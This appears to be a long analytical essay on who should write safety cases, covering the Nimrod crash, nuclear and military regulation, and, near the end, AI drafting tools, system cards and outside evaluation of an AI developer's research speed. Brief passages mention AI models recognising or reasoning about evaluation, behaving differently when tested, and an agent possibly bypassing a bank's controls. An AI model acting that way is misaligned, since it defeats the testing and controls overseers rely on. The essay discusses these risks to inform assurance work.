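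In separate slides, Kelly (2011) noted a "knowledge imbalance" in which developers know more about their products than regulators do. An owner that buys its safety case is in much the same position as the regulator, except that it also runs the plant.

Another of Kelly's traps is the "approximation to the truth", in which tidy wording obscures a gap. An author claims that "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and refers the reader to the hazard log, where the position is less simple. A careful reader will open the log and find the unresolved items, as the Nimrod team could have done. But the claim covers only identified hazards, and the log doesn't list the ones nobody thought of.

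Authors could help readers by recording their doubts. Safety engineers call these "defeaters", meaning possibilities that would undermine a claim if they were true. For the pump, one defeater would be that operators sometimes mute the sensor. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) searched two decades of research papers for published safety arguments with their defeaters, and ended up with six arguments from ten papers. The search often found papers that contained part of a safety case but did not mention defeaters. Industrial safety cases may record doubts more openly than extracts in academic papers do. But where the authors left out their doubts, an owner who did not help write the safety case has to think of them all again.

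### Keeping the case up to date

Whoever updates a safety case has to know what has changed on the plant and which parts of the argument the change affects. When a contractor wrote the case, the owner's staff see the changes and the contractor understands the argument, so there may be nobody who knows both.

*A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* describes safety arguments as "a web of dependencies". A seemingly harmless change in how operators behave can matter, and an engineer must understand how the argument fits together to trace its indirect effects. Written cases often obscure these connections. Suppose the site starts checking the pump's sensor every three months instead of every month. A broken sensor may then go unnoticed for longer. The change may also undermine another volume of the case, if that volume used the same sensor to justify leaving the pump room unstaffed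 at night. *Safety Case Development* explains that, without good software tools, only rigorous human review can keep the links between such documents consistent.

A contractor could do that review, but the owner has to ask for it, so somebody on the site must already suspect that the change matters. If every question also requires a purchase order, staff will tend to ask only about big changes, and small ones will accumulate. ONR lists failure to consider the cumulative effect of many modifications as a typical symptom of a poor safety case.

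The problem grows as equipment ages. Among the difficulties of old aircraft, Haddon-Cave listed a shrinking pool of skilled engineers, fading corporate memory and components that wear at different rates. Owners therefore need more in-house understanding just as the people who have it are retiring. Haddon-Cave also agreed with Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid that it is counterproductive to reconstruct the safety case an old system should have had when it was new. They wanted owners to look for hazards, judge whether the controls were adequate, and fix the worst problems. A consultant in a distant office will find the reconstruction easier, because it can be done from the owner's archive without seeing the plant.

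### Access to the document and freedom to change supplier

The Nimrod safety case was fully accessible from only one computer terminal, at BAE Systems' site in Chadderton, near Manchester. An engineer at RAF Kinloss, in the north of Scotland, could not simply look up its assumptions about the hot-air duct. Kelly called safety cases that nobody consults "shelf-ware", and thought a case had failed if it was so hard to approach that people were "happy never to refer to it again".

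Having a copy of the safety case solves only part of the problem. The Military Aviation Authority found that too often a safety case was just a store of evidence, with nothing connecting it to the claim that the aircraft was safe. A crew could search such a store without learning which of their procedures mattered for safety. ONR suggests that authors who write in language their users cannot understand may never have involved those users or tested the text on them.

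An owner may also find it too expensive to change consultants. In an invented example, updating the pump's fire analysis costs the existing consultant £40,000. A rival could do the work for the same amount, but would first have to spend £150,000 rebuilding the fire model and learning the plant. The existing consultant can therefore quote almost £190,000 and still be cheaper. If the owner holds the input files and employs an engineer who can explain them, the rival might need only £30,000 to get started, and the existing consultant could not charge much more than £70,000.

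An owner that cannot replace its consultant may overpay, but the bigger problem is that it will find it hard to reject the consultant's work. Being able to reject work is a large part of being an intelligent customer. Haddon-Cave warned that giving up control over thinking and decision-making could be "an irreversible mistake".

### What the contractor gains

Most consultants presumably want their safety cases to be right. They also want to be paid and to win more work, and a customer who cannot judge the argument will judge the report by other things, such as its size. Haddon-Cave thought authors often made reports long to justify the invoice and to give them a "thud factor". Some consultants told him they called the material "bumpf". Kelly regarded the "document-centric view", in which the aim is to produce a document, as the biggest trap. He also warned against "prescriptive" cases, in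 which a mass of routine detail replaces a convincing argument.

Diagrams can serve the same purpose as thick reports. Goal Structuring Notation is a method of drawing a safety argument as a chart of linked boxes, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. It can make a weak link easier to see. But Haddon-Cave had come across charts that were yards long, and Kelly described an "illusion of pictures", in which colours and complexity make author and reader overconfident.

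Padding is expensive, and it is bad for safety because it hides the few hazards that could kill people. Consultants are not the only ones who pad. The hospital teams were not billing for their work, yet one of their documents ran to 360 pages, though half had 43 pages or fewer.

A customer who commissions a safety case for existing equipment has usually already decided to keep using it. Haddon-Cave found that cases written only for compliance tended "to give the answer which the customer or designer wants". This can happen without anyone lying, because an analyst often has to choose between two defensible assumptions, one of which gives a lower risk. If a consultant takes the favourable option three times, and each choice halves the estimated risk, the estimate falls to an eighth of what it would have been, even though each assumption looks reasonable.

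Equipment designers have a further reason to prefer good news, since bad news may mean an expensive redesign. Kelly called the result the "apologetic safety case", in which the author admits that something does not work as intended and then explains why that is acceptable. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) argues more broadly that authors who presume a system is safe enough will look for evidence that confirms it. The pressure to do so increases when they write the case after the design is finished, because by then the customer wants to be told that the system is safe.

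Consultants are also under pressure to win repeat business, and one who advises a client to shut down a plant may not get the next contract. Recommending further study is easier, because the consultant then neither refuses the client nor vouches for the plant, and may be hired to do the study. When a report recommends "further work", the owner should ask whether the plant can safely run until that work is done. The owner's own engineers have managers to please too, but they will still be on the site if their answer turns out to be wrong.

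### Reviewers who depend on the same client

An owner can hire an independent reviewer to check a contractor's work, as the Ministry of Defence did when it appointed QinetiQ to advise on the Nimrod. *The Nimrod Review*, in the summary that Parallel Project Training reproduces, calls QinetiQ's approach "fundamentally lax and compliant" and recommends correcting flaws in the "triangular" relationship between the Ministry, BAE Systems and QinetiQ. Such a reviewer is independent of the contractor but still depends on the client, whose project manager may want a signature by a certain date and may also decide who reviews the next project.

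Even a reviewer who is unafraid to object may miss the same things as the author. Suppose a contractor's safety case leaves out 10 hazards. A reviewer who knows the plant might find 6 of them. Someone who reads only the report might find 1, perhaps because two chapters contradict each other.

The owner then hires another reviewer who knows the plant and also finds 60% of whatever is missing. If the two reviewers' oversights are unrelated, the second finds an average of 2.4 of the remaining 4 hazards and leaves 1.6. But if they trained at the same firm and have the same blind spots, the second finds the same 6 hazards and misses the same 4. The owner has then paid for two reviews and learned no more than from one, and may take the matching lists as confirmation that the search is complete.

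Extra reviewers who read only the report are a poor substitute for one who knows the plant. If each finds a tenth of the hazards that remain, it takes nine of them to do slightly better than that one reviewer.

The figure of 1.6 is optimistic, because some hazards are hard for anyone to see. Suppose 6 of the 10 are fairly obvious, and a knowledgeable reviewer has a 90% chance of finding each. The other 4 are obscure, with a 15% chance each. One reviewer still finds 6 on average, but two working independently now miss about 3, nearly all of them obscure. The owner would do better to choose reviewers with different experience, such as a fire modeller and a mechanic, than two fire modellers from different companies.

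Audits rarely make up for this loss. A former railway inspector, Major Holden, told Cullen that auditors "tended to chase paper trails" when they should have checked what was happening in practice. They seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. An auditor can confirm that a reviewer signed the report and still find none of the hazards the reviewer missed.

### How good the evidence is

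Much of this evidence comes from accident inquiries and from audits that regulators began because they were already worried. Investigators can explain in detail how a particular safety case failed, but they do not see a representative sample of safety cases. If four in five owners used consultants, then consultants would have written about four in five bad cases even if hiring them made no difference to quality. Haddon-Cave's twelve faults are also his judgement of a type of document, and he gives no figures for how common each one was.

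*The folly of ‘paper safety’*, a summary of the Review by the safety consultancy Risktec, points out that industries with a longer history of safety cases than the military had struggled with similar faults. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* concludes that, across industries, there are many more examples of ineffective use than of good practice. Outsourcing cannot be the whole explanation, because in-house authors can commit most of the twelve faults, such as writing obscurely, ignoring wear and assuming from the start that the equipment is safe. The Ministry's own staff rated the Nimrod's fatal hazard "Tolerable".

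Some evidence points the other way. British Energy's civil engineers used contractors and checked their designs rigorously. In commercial aviation, the airline does not write and own one overall safety case. According to the Military Aviation Authority, the manufacturer, the maintenance organisation and the airline each argue for the safety of their own part, and this works because airliners operate in a stable and well-understood setting. Military aircraft do not operate in such a setting. An owner's need for its own argument therefore seems to depend on how far its use of the equipment departs from what the designer expected. The Nimrod, with its refuelling equipment and extended service life, had departed a long way from those expectations.

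Writing the case in-house also has drawbacks. Liberati and colleagues found that the work took up scarce skill and time, and one hospital site never produced its safety case. Teams identified hazards that front-line staff could not fix, and some that even the hospital's board could not control. Senior leaders had to decide whether to spend money on a predicted danger or on something that had already harmed patients, and some doubted that a safety case added much to the risk registers they already kept. Some teams also used their safety cases to win attention and resources from management, though this gave them a reason to reveal problems that a consultant might have played down.

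Sujan and colleagues had raised the more basic question of whether safety cases improve safety at all, whoever writes them. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021), in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, found very little research that evaluated the practice as a whole, though all three work in the field. The main study, by Rinehart and colleagues in 2017, relied on earlier literature and on interviews with practitioners about their own experience. Reports of successful projects were detailed anecdotes. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that safety cases might do harm even if they cost nothing, and Habli and his co-authors accept that the risk of confirmation bias is a credible objection. Other critics would rather spend the money on following detailed technical standards.

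Evidence on whether safety cases work is hard to gather, because companies rarely publish them, researchers lack control groups, and no manager is likely to pay for two safety regimes on one project to compare them. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins do not conclude that safety cases fail. They think the useful question is when, if ever, a safety case does more good than the alternatives. They also expect safety case work to have at least some effect on an engineering project, unless that work is so isolated that the people who develop or run the system never see it. An outsourced case that nobody on the site has read is nearly that isolated.

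In a November update, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) reported that several leading AI developers referred to safety cases in their risk management frameworks, though the method's suitability for general-purpose AI remained contested. It also cited an analysis by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) of 20 organisations that report on how they manage AI risks. Few of them systematically checked whether their documented controls matched what happened in practice.

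Haddon-Cave, the railway inspector and the nuclear inspectors therefore base their argument against outsourcing more on investigation and professional experience than on measurement. Haddon-Cave warned that outsourcing can be "corrosive to in-house skills, culture and corporate memory", and researchers could test this. They could take pairs of similar plants, one with a safety case written by its own staff and one with a safety case it bought, and ask the operators which assumptions the safety case depends on. They could then change a small detail on paper, such as the grade of oil in a pump, and measure how long each site took to notice that its safety case no longer held.

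## What changed after Nimrod, and what can still be contracted out

Despite what he found in the Nimrod files, Haddon-Cave told the Ministry of Defence to keep safety cases, provided that it took the work back from industry. In his 2017 speech to nuclear engineers, he called safety cases "invaluable" but warned that they could become a "comfort blanket" for people who did not want to face the risks.

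Under his recommendations, each type of aircraft would have one concise "Risk Case" covering its whole life, backed by a single register of risks. The regulator or the armed services would write and maintain it, and industry would hand back any safety cases it was already managing. Front-line crews and mechanics would have a major role. He summarised what a Risk Case should be with the acronym SHAPED, which stands for succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite.

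The "home-grown" rule goes further than ONR's requirements for nuclear licensees, who may pay a contractor to write a safety case if they can judge the result. The rule suited the Ministry, which already employed the people who flew and repaired the Nimrod, but it is harder to follow for a company with one small plant and a handful of engineers.

Haddon-Cave proposed the new name because he wanted authors to think about managing risk rather than assume safety. Like McDermid and Kelly at York, he thought a case should argue that "the risks are controlled", since no system is absolutely safe. For the oil-lubricated pump, that means listing the ways the oil could catch fire and recording which ones nobody has dealt with yet.

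### The government's answer

On 16 December 2009, seven weeks after the Review came out, the Defence Secretary, Bob Ainsworth, set out the Ministry's plans in the Commons. He had accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations. In a statement issued the same day, titled *Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave (2009) praised the Ministry's speed and welcomed its new approach to safety cases.

The figure of 80 is a little generous, because the minister accepted 62 recommendations in full and 18 only "in principle", according to the Ministry of Defence's (2016) answer to a freedom of information request. One of the 18 was Haddon-Cave's call for ring-fenced money and staff for the new aviation regulator, but the Ministry left the regulator to seek budget changes through the department's ordinary planning process. In 2012 the MAA External Audit Panel reported in *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* that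 the regulator had never reached its full number of staff.

Ainsworth rejected four recommendations outright. He refused to adopt the name "Risk Case", rename a senior post, move the job of clearing aircraft for service into the new regulator, or set up a professional body for safety experts. The professional body was probably a bigger loss than the name, because it might have given the Ministry an outside measure of which consultants were competent and which of its own staff were competent to question them.

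### A regulator for military aircraft

The Ministry created the Military Aviation Authority on 1 April 2010, and it was fully operational by 20 February 2012. Its head is a three-star officer, the rank of an air marshal, and its rules bind the armed services, the Ministry's own purchasing staff and industry. It published a single rewritten set of regulations in July 2011, after looking at nuclear regulation and other models. Engineers in airworthiness posts can now bypass their chain of command and go to the regulator, whereas the leader of the Nimrod team had no such independent body to turn to.

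The Ministry also made named people, called duty holders, answerable for risk to life. They are the head of the service, a senior commander and the commander of the unit. In nuclear law, by contrast, the dutyholder is a company.

The outside panel found in 2012 that duty holders understood their responsibilities, but it also found weaknesses that matter to an intelligent customer. The Authority ran a database of incidents across military aviation, but its staff had been kept too busy with other work to make full use of it. Such a database could help someone spot a pattern like the fuel leaks on Harriers and Tornados, whose relevance to the Nimrod nobody had considered. Senior airworthiness engineers now had to be chartered and have front-line experience, but people told the panel they were unsure what counted as experience for a civilian, or how recent a military engineer's experience had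 to be. The nuclear inspectors had raised a similar issue in 1999 when they asked staff when they had last done the work.

### Who owns a military safety case now

Under the Military Aviation Authority's *RA 1205*, the regulation on aircraft safety cases, each case has one owner at a time. While the Ministry is buying a new aircraft, the owner is the senior responsible owner, the person accountable for delivering the programme. Before the aircraft flies in service, ownership passes to the operating duty holder, the commander answerable for the lives at risk. A company that flies military aircraft under contract must also own a safety case.

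Haddon-Cave had wanted the regulator to own the safety case. The regulator would then have been judging its own argument, and the Military Aviation Authority says in its manual that it is separate from the rest of the Ministry to avoid this. But unlike the regulator, the senior responsible owner who holds the case has a stake in the programme, because they have to deliver an aircraft and bad news about safety may delay it. The future operating duty holder therefore has to endorse the case at two points when the Ministry decides whether to commit money, and the Authority examines it at both.

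Once the aircraft is in service, the operating duty holder must review the case at least every 12 months, and again when a new person takes over the post. After each review, the duty holder signs a safety statement personally declaring that the risks to life are tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. The statement also lists any areas of concern and goes to the head of the service. It is harder to sign this statement casually than to accept a contractor's slides, because the duty holder commands the people who will fly.

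A major incident, a significant airworthiness concern, a change in how the aircraft is used or any plan to change its retirement date should also prompt a review. In the Nimrod's last years, a hot-air duct burst on XV227, the fleet took on heavy work in two wars, and the replacement aircraft ran late. Each would now be a reason to reopen the safety case. The owner must also deal explicitly with unusually risky activities, and the regulation lists air-to-air refuelling as one.

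The checking is weaker once an aircraft has entered service. Before then, an independent assessor who is free of undue commercial pressure and pressure of rank must examine the safety case. Afterwards, the duty holder checks it each year, mainly through a working group they chair. A change notice from the Military Aviation Authority lists both arrangements as new in the current version. If the aircraft's use changes, the duty holder must "strongly consider" another independent assessment, but may decide against it. An aircraft could therefore fly for decades with the duty holder confirming their own safety case each year.

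### What industry still supplies

Haddon-Cave wanted the services to stop outsourcing safety cases and make them "home-grown". *RA 1205* requires the owner to develop and manage the case, but it does not ban contractors from drafting it.

The Military Aviation Authority divides a safety case's main claim into two parts, that the aircraft is safe to operate and that people operate it safely. The manufacturer can supply much of the evidence for the first part, such as design analysis and test results. It cannot show that crews have kept up their practice, that the airfield is suitable or that mechanics follow the maintenance schedule. According to the Authority, people used to wrongly call the equipment assessment a safety case and then treat it as the case for the whole operation.

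The owner has to tell the head of each supporting organisation what the organisation is responsible for and how its work fits into the safety argument. The organisation must report any deficiency that could affect the case. BAE Systems would have had a clear duty under this rule to tell the Ministry how many Nimrod hazards it had left open. But the rule works only if suppliers are honest, so the owner still needs a way to check what they report.

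The Authority's manual gives a good example. Suppose a squadron's safety case claims that its aircrew are competent, but a separate training unit taught them. The squadron records what the course covers and the standard for passing, arranges for the unit to report any shortfall in the training, and tests new arrivals itself. It does not have to re-examine the whole course. The tests take little effort and do not depend on the training unit noticing or admitting its own mistakes.

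For equipment projects more generally, the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) describes a safety case that combines information from contractors and the Ministry. Suitably qualified people must write it, with independent review where necessary. A project may pass a milestone with some safety questions unanswered, but the project team must then work out how to tell users about the resulting limits, how to enforce them, and whether they might interact dangerously. The Ministry warns teams not to rush these decisions to meet a deadline.

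The same procedure is less reassuring about older equipment with no safety case. The Ministry of Defence expects that "the majority, and most likely all" of the hazards will already have been identified and controlled, which is close to the belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway". The procedure does call for a fresh look at the likely risks, using accident and defect records as well as anecdotal evidence, and such a look at the Nimrod should have turned up the fuel leaks.

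British nuclear regulation is in a similar position. ONR says the Nimrod Review's recommendations informed its 2026 guide, and it refers inspectors to the Review's chapters on the safety case, but it did not adopt the ban on outsourcing.

### Whether the reforms held

The Military Aviation Authority reported that a 2014 audit found the Ministry had implemented the remaining Haddon-Cave recommendations as intended.

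The Authority's own inspections, however, found poor understanding of how to develop and use a robust safety case, especially while the Ministry was buying a new aircraft. Hazards that might have been designed out then had to be managed in service, often by restricting what the aircraft could do. The Military Aviation Authority's *Implementation of improved Air System Safety Case Regulation* (2019) added that safety cases often remained centred on equipment and led by the delivery team. Delivery teams were previously called integrated project teams, and it was an integrated project team that mishandled the Nimrod's safety case, so nearly ten years after the Review, much of the work was still in the same part of the Ministry.

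The two findings are compatible. An auditor can confirm that the Ministry has appointed duty holders and issued regulations, but it takes longer to find out whether a commander understands the argument that an aircraft is safe. The Authority found the problem itself and rewrote its safety case regulation in response, which nobody in the Ministry had done for the Nimrod.

Lack of money still threatens safety. Defence Equipment & Support is the part of the Ministry that buys and supports equipment. Twenty years after the crash, its *Remembering Nimrod XV230* (September 2026) quoted its director of engineering, Stephen Wilcock, as saying that the organisation faced "significant resource challenges", which must not distract it from delivering safe equipment. The Ministry now has a regulator that can refuse to accept a weak safety case, but the regulator is part of the Ministry and gets its budget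 from it.

### The case for contractors

Haddon-Cave's objection to outsourcing came from an investigation of a very bad example, and there are good reasons for an owner to use outsiders.

Timing is the most important reason to let contractors write parts of a safety case. A safety case does the most good while engineers can still change the design, and at that stage the future operator may not exist or may have no staff. A pump designer who has to write down why a bearing failure will not cause a fire may switch to a non-flammable oil while the change costs almost nothing. The operator's engineers might reach the same conclusion five years later and find that the seals have to be replaced as well. An owner that insisted on writing everything itself would lose the chance to make such changes early.

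The 1999 nuclear inspectors were right that expertise fades without use, but this is a reason to hire contractors as well as a reason not to. If a small site needs a fire model once every two years and a consultant builds 15 a year, then after a decade the site's own analyst will have built 5 and the consultant 150. The analyst will know the building far better, but will be much more likely to mistype a figure for a wall and not notice that the answer looks wrong. If a small operator employed a specialist in every subject, most of them would be out of practice.

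Outsiders may also have seen the same hazard elsewhere. The Military Aviation Authority expects people who write safety cases to draw on good practice from other aircraft and the wider aviation industry. A consultant who has worked for several fleets may bring that knowledge without anyone having to look for it. The Authority itself hired an outside partnership, Niteworks, to find out why military safety cases were working badly. It then decided to accept the recommendations and wrote the relevant ones into its own rules.

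Staff turnover is another problem for a purely in-house approach. The Ministry of Defence lists its own high turnover and trouble with corporate memory among the reasons for keeping written safety cases. The contractor's staff may know an aircraft's history better than the ministry's do, since an officer may hold a post for only a few years while an engineer at the manufacturer may have worked on the aircraft for twenty.

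In-house authors are not independent either, because a junior officer wants a good appraisal from the commander whose aircraft is under review, much as a consultant wants another contract. For this reason, the Authority warns about rank as well as money when it describes who may check a safety case.

These points justify contracting out much of the work, but they would not have excused the Nimrod project team, whose problem was that it did not read the reports or talk to the crews. They also give an owner with high turnover a reason to keep some permanent civilian engineers, because otherwise only its supplier will remember why the design is safe.

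### What an owner can buy

An owner can usually contract out individual pieces of evidence, because it can specify what it wants and check the result against the plant. Contracting out the reasoning that connects them is much riskier, because dangerous gaps often lie between different suppliers' work.

Suppose one contractor shows that the pump's temperature sensor works, and another shows that the standby pump starts within ten seconds if the main one stops. Both reports are correct. But the sensor and the standby pump get power from the same electrical cabinet, which stands beside the main pump. If the cabinet fails, the site loses both at once. Neither contractor had any reason to mention the other's equipment, so somebody at the site has to compare the two reports.

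| Task | Can an outsider do it? | What the owner has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations, tests and inspections | Yes | Set the question, check the inputs against the real plant, and accept or reject the result |
| Drafting the document | Yes | Work through the argument with the author and be able to explain it afterwards |
| Finding hazards | Partly | Bring in operators and mechanics, and describe how people really use the equipment |
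| Independent review | Yes, and often better than an insider | Define the job, then ask what the reviewer read and what was wrong with it |
| Setting limits, instructions and training | Partly | Make sure that staff can follow them, and that they do |
| Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable | No | Make the decision, record the reasons and put a name to it |
| Noticing that the case no longer holds | No | Keep people on site who know what the argument assumes |

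Hazard identification is the hardest task to classify as one that can or can't be contracted out. An experienced outsider can run the sessions well, and may ask questions that the staff stopped asking years ago. But if the owner sends only a project manager, the hazard list will describe the plant as the manual presents it, which may differ from how it runs. Sending two operators and a mechanic for two days would cost little compared with the consultant's fee, and would probably improve the result more than a longer report would.

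An owner that cannot do the "No" rows, even with advisers to help it, should not be running the equipment.

### AI as an outside author

ONR's June 2026 guide merges two older ones. ONR says the standards it expects have not fundamentally changed, except for the addition of guidance on AI. That guidance is two sentences, about openness and oversight, which ONR describes as initial expectations until it finishes revising its Safety Assessment Principles. Neither sentence covers how licensees should check an AI system's output.

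Much of what goes wrong with consultants could also go wrong with AI systems. An AI system works from the documents people give it, as a back-office consultant does. If the Nimrod team had been able to use one and had given it only the original design papers, it could easily have made the same false statement that the hot-air duct ran only during engine start, and its clearer prose would have made the error harder to suspect.

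The same tool might be more useful for finding faults in a safety case. Given the draft, the maintenance records and the aircrew manual, it could list every statement in the draft that the other documents appear to contradict. The Nimrod safety case's estimate of how often fuel couplings leaked would have been a good statement to check this way. An engineer would still have to choose the documents and decide which contradictions matter. The tool would also miss anything nobody had written down, such as a night shift muting a sensor.

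AI drafting also makes it less clear what counts as "home-grown" work. A licensee's own engineer might ask an AI system for a fire argument, tidy the text and submit it. The work is in-house on paper, but the engineer may understand the argument no better than if a consultant had written it. Because nobody thought of it as a purchase, nobody wrote a specification or walked round the pump room, and no named person formally accepted the work. Licensees would be sensible to put AI drafts through the same steps as bought-in work. They should also make consultants declare their use of AI, because a licensee cannot be open with ONR about AI use it has not been told about.

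Faster drafting makes checking a larger share of the work. If a consultant takes 60 days to write a safety case and the owner's engineer takes 10 days to check it, checking is a seventh of the work. If AI cuts the writing to 2 days, checking becomes five-sixths, and a manager who wants further savings will look there next. Faster drafting may also tempt authors to write more, and overlong safety cases were already a problem before AI.

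A small operator, though, could use the time AI saves to do more of the work itself. One that could never spare an engineer for 60 days might spare one for 20, and use AI to format the document, check cross-references and turn rough notes into readable English. The engineer would spend most of those days in the plant with the operators, working out the argument. An inspector cannot tell from disclosure alone which of these happened, but should get a better idea by asking the engineer to explain, without the document or the tool, what would make the argument fail.

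## What AI developers tell deployers, and whether the nuclear comparison holds

An engineer who drafts a safety case with an AI tool can check the draft against the plant. A hospital that uses AI to handle patients' records has a harder job, because the AI system is itself the equipment whose safety must be judged, and the company that built it can change it. The hospital has to judge the system largely on what that company tells it.

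A fictional hospital buys a tool to draft discharge letters, which tell a patient's family doctor what happened on the ward and which drugs to continue. Ward doctors stop one patient's blood thinner because she is bleeding, but the letter leaves this out. The family doctor renews the prescription, and she bleeds again. Before using the tool, the hospital needs an argument that this won't happen. The argument might be that the tool copies the drugs from the ward's chart and a doctor reads every letter before signing it. The hospital can check for itself whether its doctors read the letters, but at first, most of what it knows about the tool's reliability will come from the supplier.

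### What arrives with the model

The fullest document is usually the system card, a report that a developer publishes with a new model. It covers what the model can do, how the developer tested it and what problems the developer found. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5, launched in June 2026, ran to 319 pages, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. Developers also publish safety frameworks, in which they commit to extra precautions if a model gains certain dangerous capabilities. The frameworks mostly cover catastrophes, such as AI helping someone make a biological weapon. Test scores appear in system cards, launch announcements and public rankings.

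In their standard terms of use, however, developers commonly tell customers to check the output themselves, and disclaim any warranty that it is accurate. Some developers also hold certificates, but these normally cover the company's procedures. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, covers whether an organisation has sound processes for matters such as assessing risk, so an auditor can certify a developer against it without looking at any discharge letters.

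The hospital often buys the tool from a software firm that built it on another company's model, and never deals with that company. The firm knows its own tool well but may know no more about the model's training than the hospital does.

### One system card and one hospital

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, has sections on alignment (whether a model does what its developer and users intend) and on cases in which the model reasons about how it will be graded. In a shorter overview, OpenAI called Astra "significantly safer" than its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in higher-risk scenarios. The company tested both models with difficult requests from real users and from testers trying to provoke bad behaviour. Astra handled harmful requests more safely, refused fewer harmless ones and applied age limits more consistently to users under 18.

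These results are useful, but they compare Astra with another model, and the hospital needs to know how many of its letters will be wrong. If a new model halved the rate of dangerous errors from 4 letters in 1,000 to 2, a hospital producing 200 letters a day would still have about 146 dangerous letters a year for its doctors to catch.

OpenAI could not have put the missing information in the card, because it doesn't know how the hospital works. One ward may record stopped drugs in a separate field, while another writes "hold" in the margin of a paper chart that somebody later scans. The doctor who signs the letters may have two minutes for each. A bank using the same model to sort customer complaints would find different information missing from the card, such as whether the model follows the bank's rules on compensation, or whether a clerk with 90 cases a day still reads the tool's reasons.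 An office that uses the model to tidy up meeting minutes may not need any of this information.

OpenAI admits the general limitation. On 9 September it added to the card that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It also told readers to weigh its results alongside the remaining failures, the limits of its monitoring, and its findings on evaluation awareness (a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested).

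Safeguards can also affect a deployer for reasons unrelated to its work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, describes one model in two forms. Fable, the form for general use, has extra safeguards that stop it doing certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. A hospital microbiologist or a bank's security team may run into restrictions that Anthropic designed to stop attackers. They should find out which tasks those restrictions block before relying on the tool.

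### What the deployer can test for itself

A deployer can't see the training or the full test results, but it can try the tool on its own work. If the hospital checked 3,000 letters and found no dangerous errors, it could be about 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 1,000. At five minutes a letter, the check would take 250 hours, or nearly seven weeks' work for one pharmacist. A large hospital could spare the time. A small clinic that sends 20 letters a week would need almost three years to produce that many letters, and by then the supplier would probably have replaced the model.

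The hospital should also run the same letter through the tool more than once, because a single try can overstate how reliable the tool is. Suppose the tool gets 98% of letters right on one try. If its errors are random, it will get the same letter right five times in a row only about 90% of the time. If it always fails on the same few letters, repetition will make no difference, and a tester can list the problem cases and avoid using the tool for them.

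A safety case depends on how badly the tool can perform, which an average score doesn't show. The hospital should therefore include its hardest material in the test, such as scans of handwritten drug charts.

Asking the doctors whether they like the tool is a poor substitute for checking its letters. They could honestly report that it saves them an hour a day without knowing how many of the letters were wrong. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work, while outside evaluators estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The two figures measure different things, and the evaluators treated the polls as very loose evidence.

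Even careful testing may not be enough for some risks, because an AI model, unlike a pump bearing, might behave differently when it is being tested. This matters little for most discharge letters, but it matters more to a bank that lets an AI agent move money and wants to know whether the agent would ever bypass the bank's controls.

### Models that change after the test

The hospital's 3,000 letters are evidence about the version of the model that wrote them. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists two October 2026 updates that covered GPT-6 Luna, another model in the Astra family. Either might have improved the letters, but the hospital would have had to test again to find out.

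Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June and corrected the model's *System Card* (2026) two days later. One correction concerned Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business. Anthropic had first written that Fable 5 did best at maximum "effort", a setting that controls how much computation the model spends on a task. The model had in fact done best at the lower "high" setting. A customer who followed the original card might have paid more for a worse result.

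According to a copy of the card's change log, Anthropic also revised its safeguards on requests about developing advanced AI so that an Opus model took over when they were triggered. That change would not have affected discharge letters. But on 12 June, according to Bike4Mind, the company suspended all access to Fable 5 after a US export-control directive, and any hospital that had switched to it that week would have had to go back to writing its own letters.

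Business customers can often stay on a fixed version of a model for a time, which lets them test a new version before switching. They can also choose a model with downloadable weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and run a copy that nobody else can alter, but then they need staff who can run it. In either case, the contract with the software firm should require notice before the firm changes the underlying model, and somebody at the hospital has to know what to do when the notice arrives.

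### What an outside evaluator found at Anthropic

A hospital might hope that specialists with better access have already checked the developer's claims. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has done some of this at Anthropic. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters because a company has less time to notice dangers when its models improve faster than expected.

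Anthropic publishes risk reports, which assess the dangers its models pose. In a May review, METR (2026) found that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion on this subject. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its model, and METR thought the survey's size, questions and framing made it weak evidence.

Anthropic's next report came out in August. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the public version described a significant gain in research speed from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". That factor mattered because Anthropic's safety policy counts a doubling of the pace that is plausibly due to AI as dramatic acceleration, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Brinsa adds that Anthropic was less certain in a private version of the report. Its central estimate there was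 just below 2, and it thought this more likely too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR used the private report's figures to calculate that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

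METR published that review on 5 November alongside a longer investigation. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing about 15 people and studying internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. The evaluators did not ask for or receive access to try the unreleased models. Most concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain, and would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

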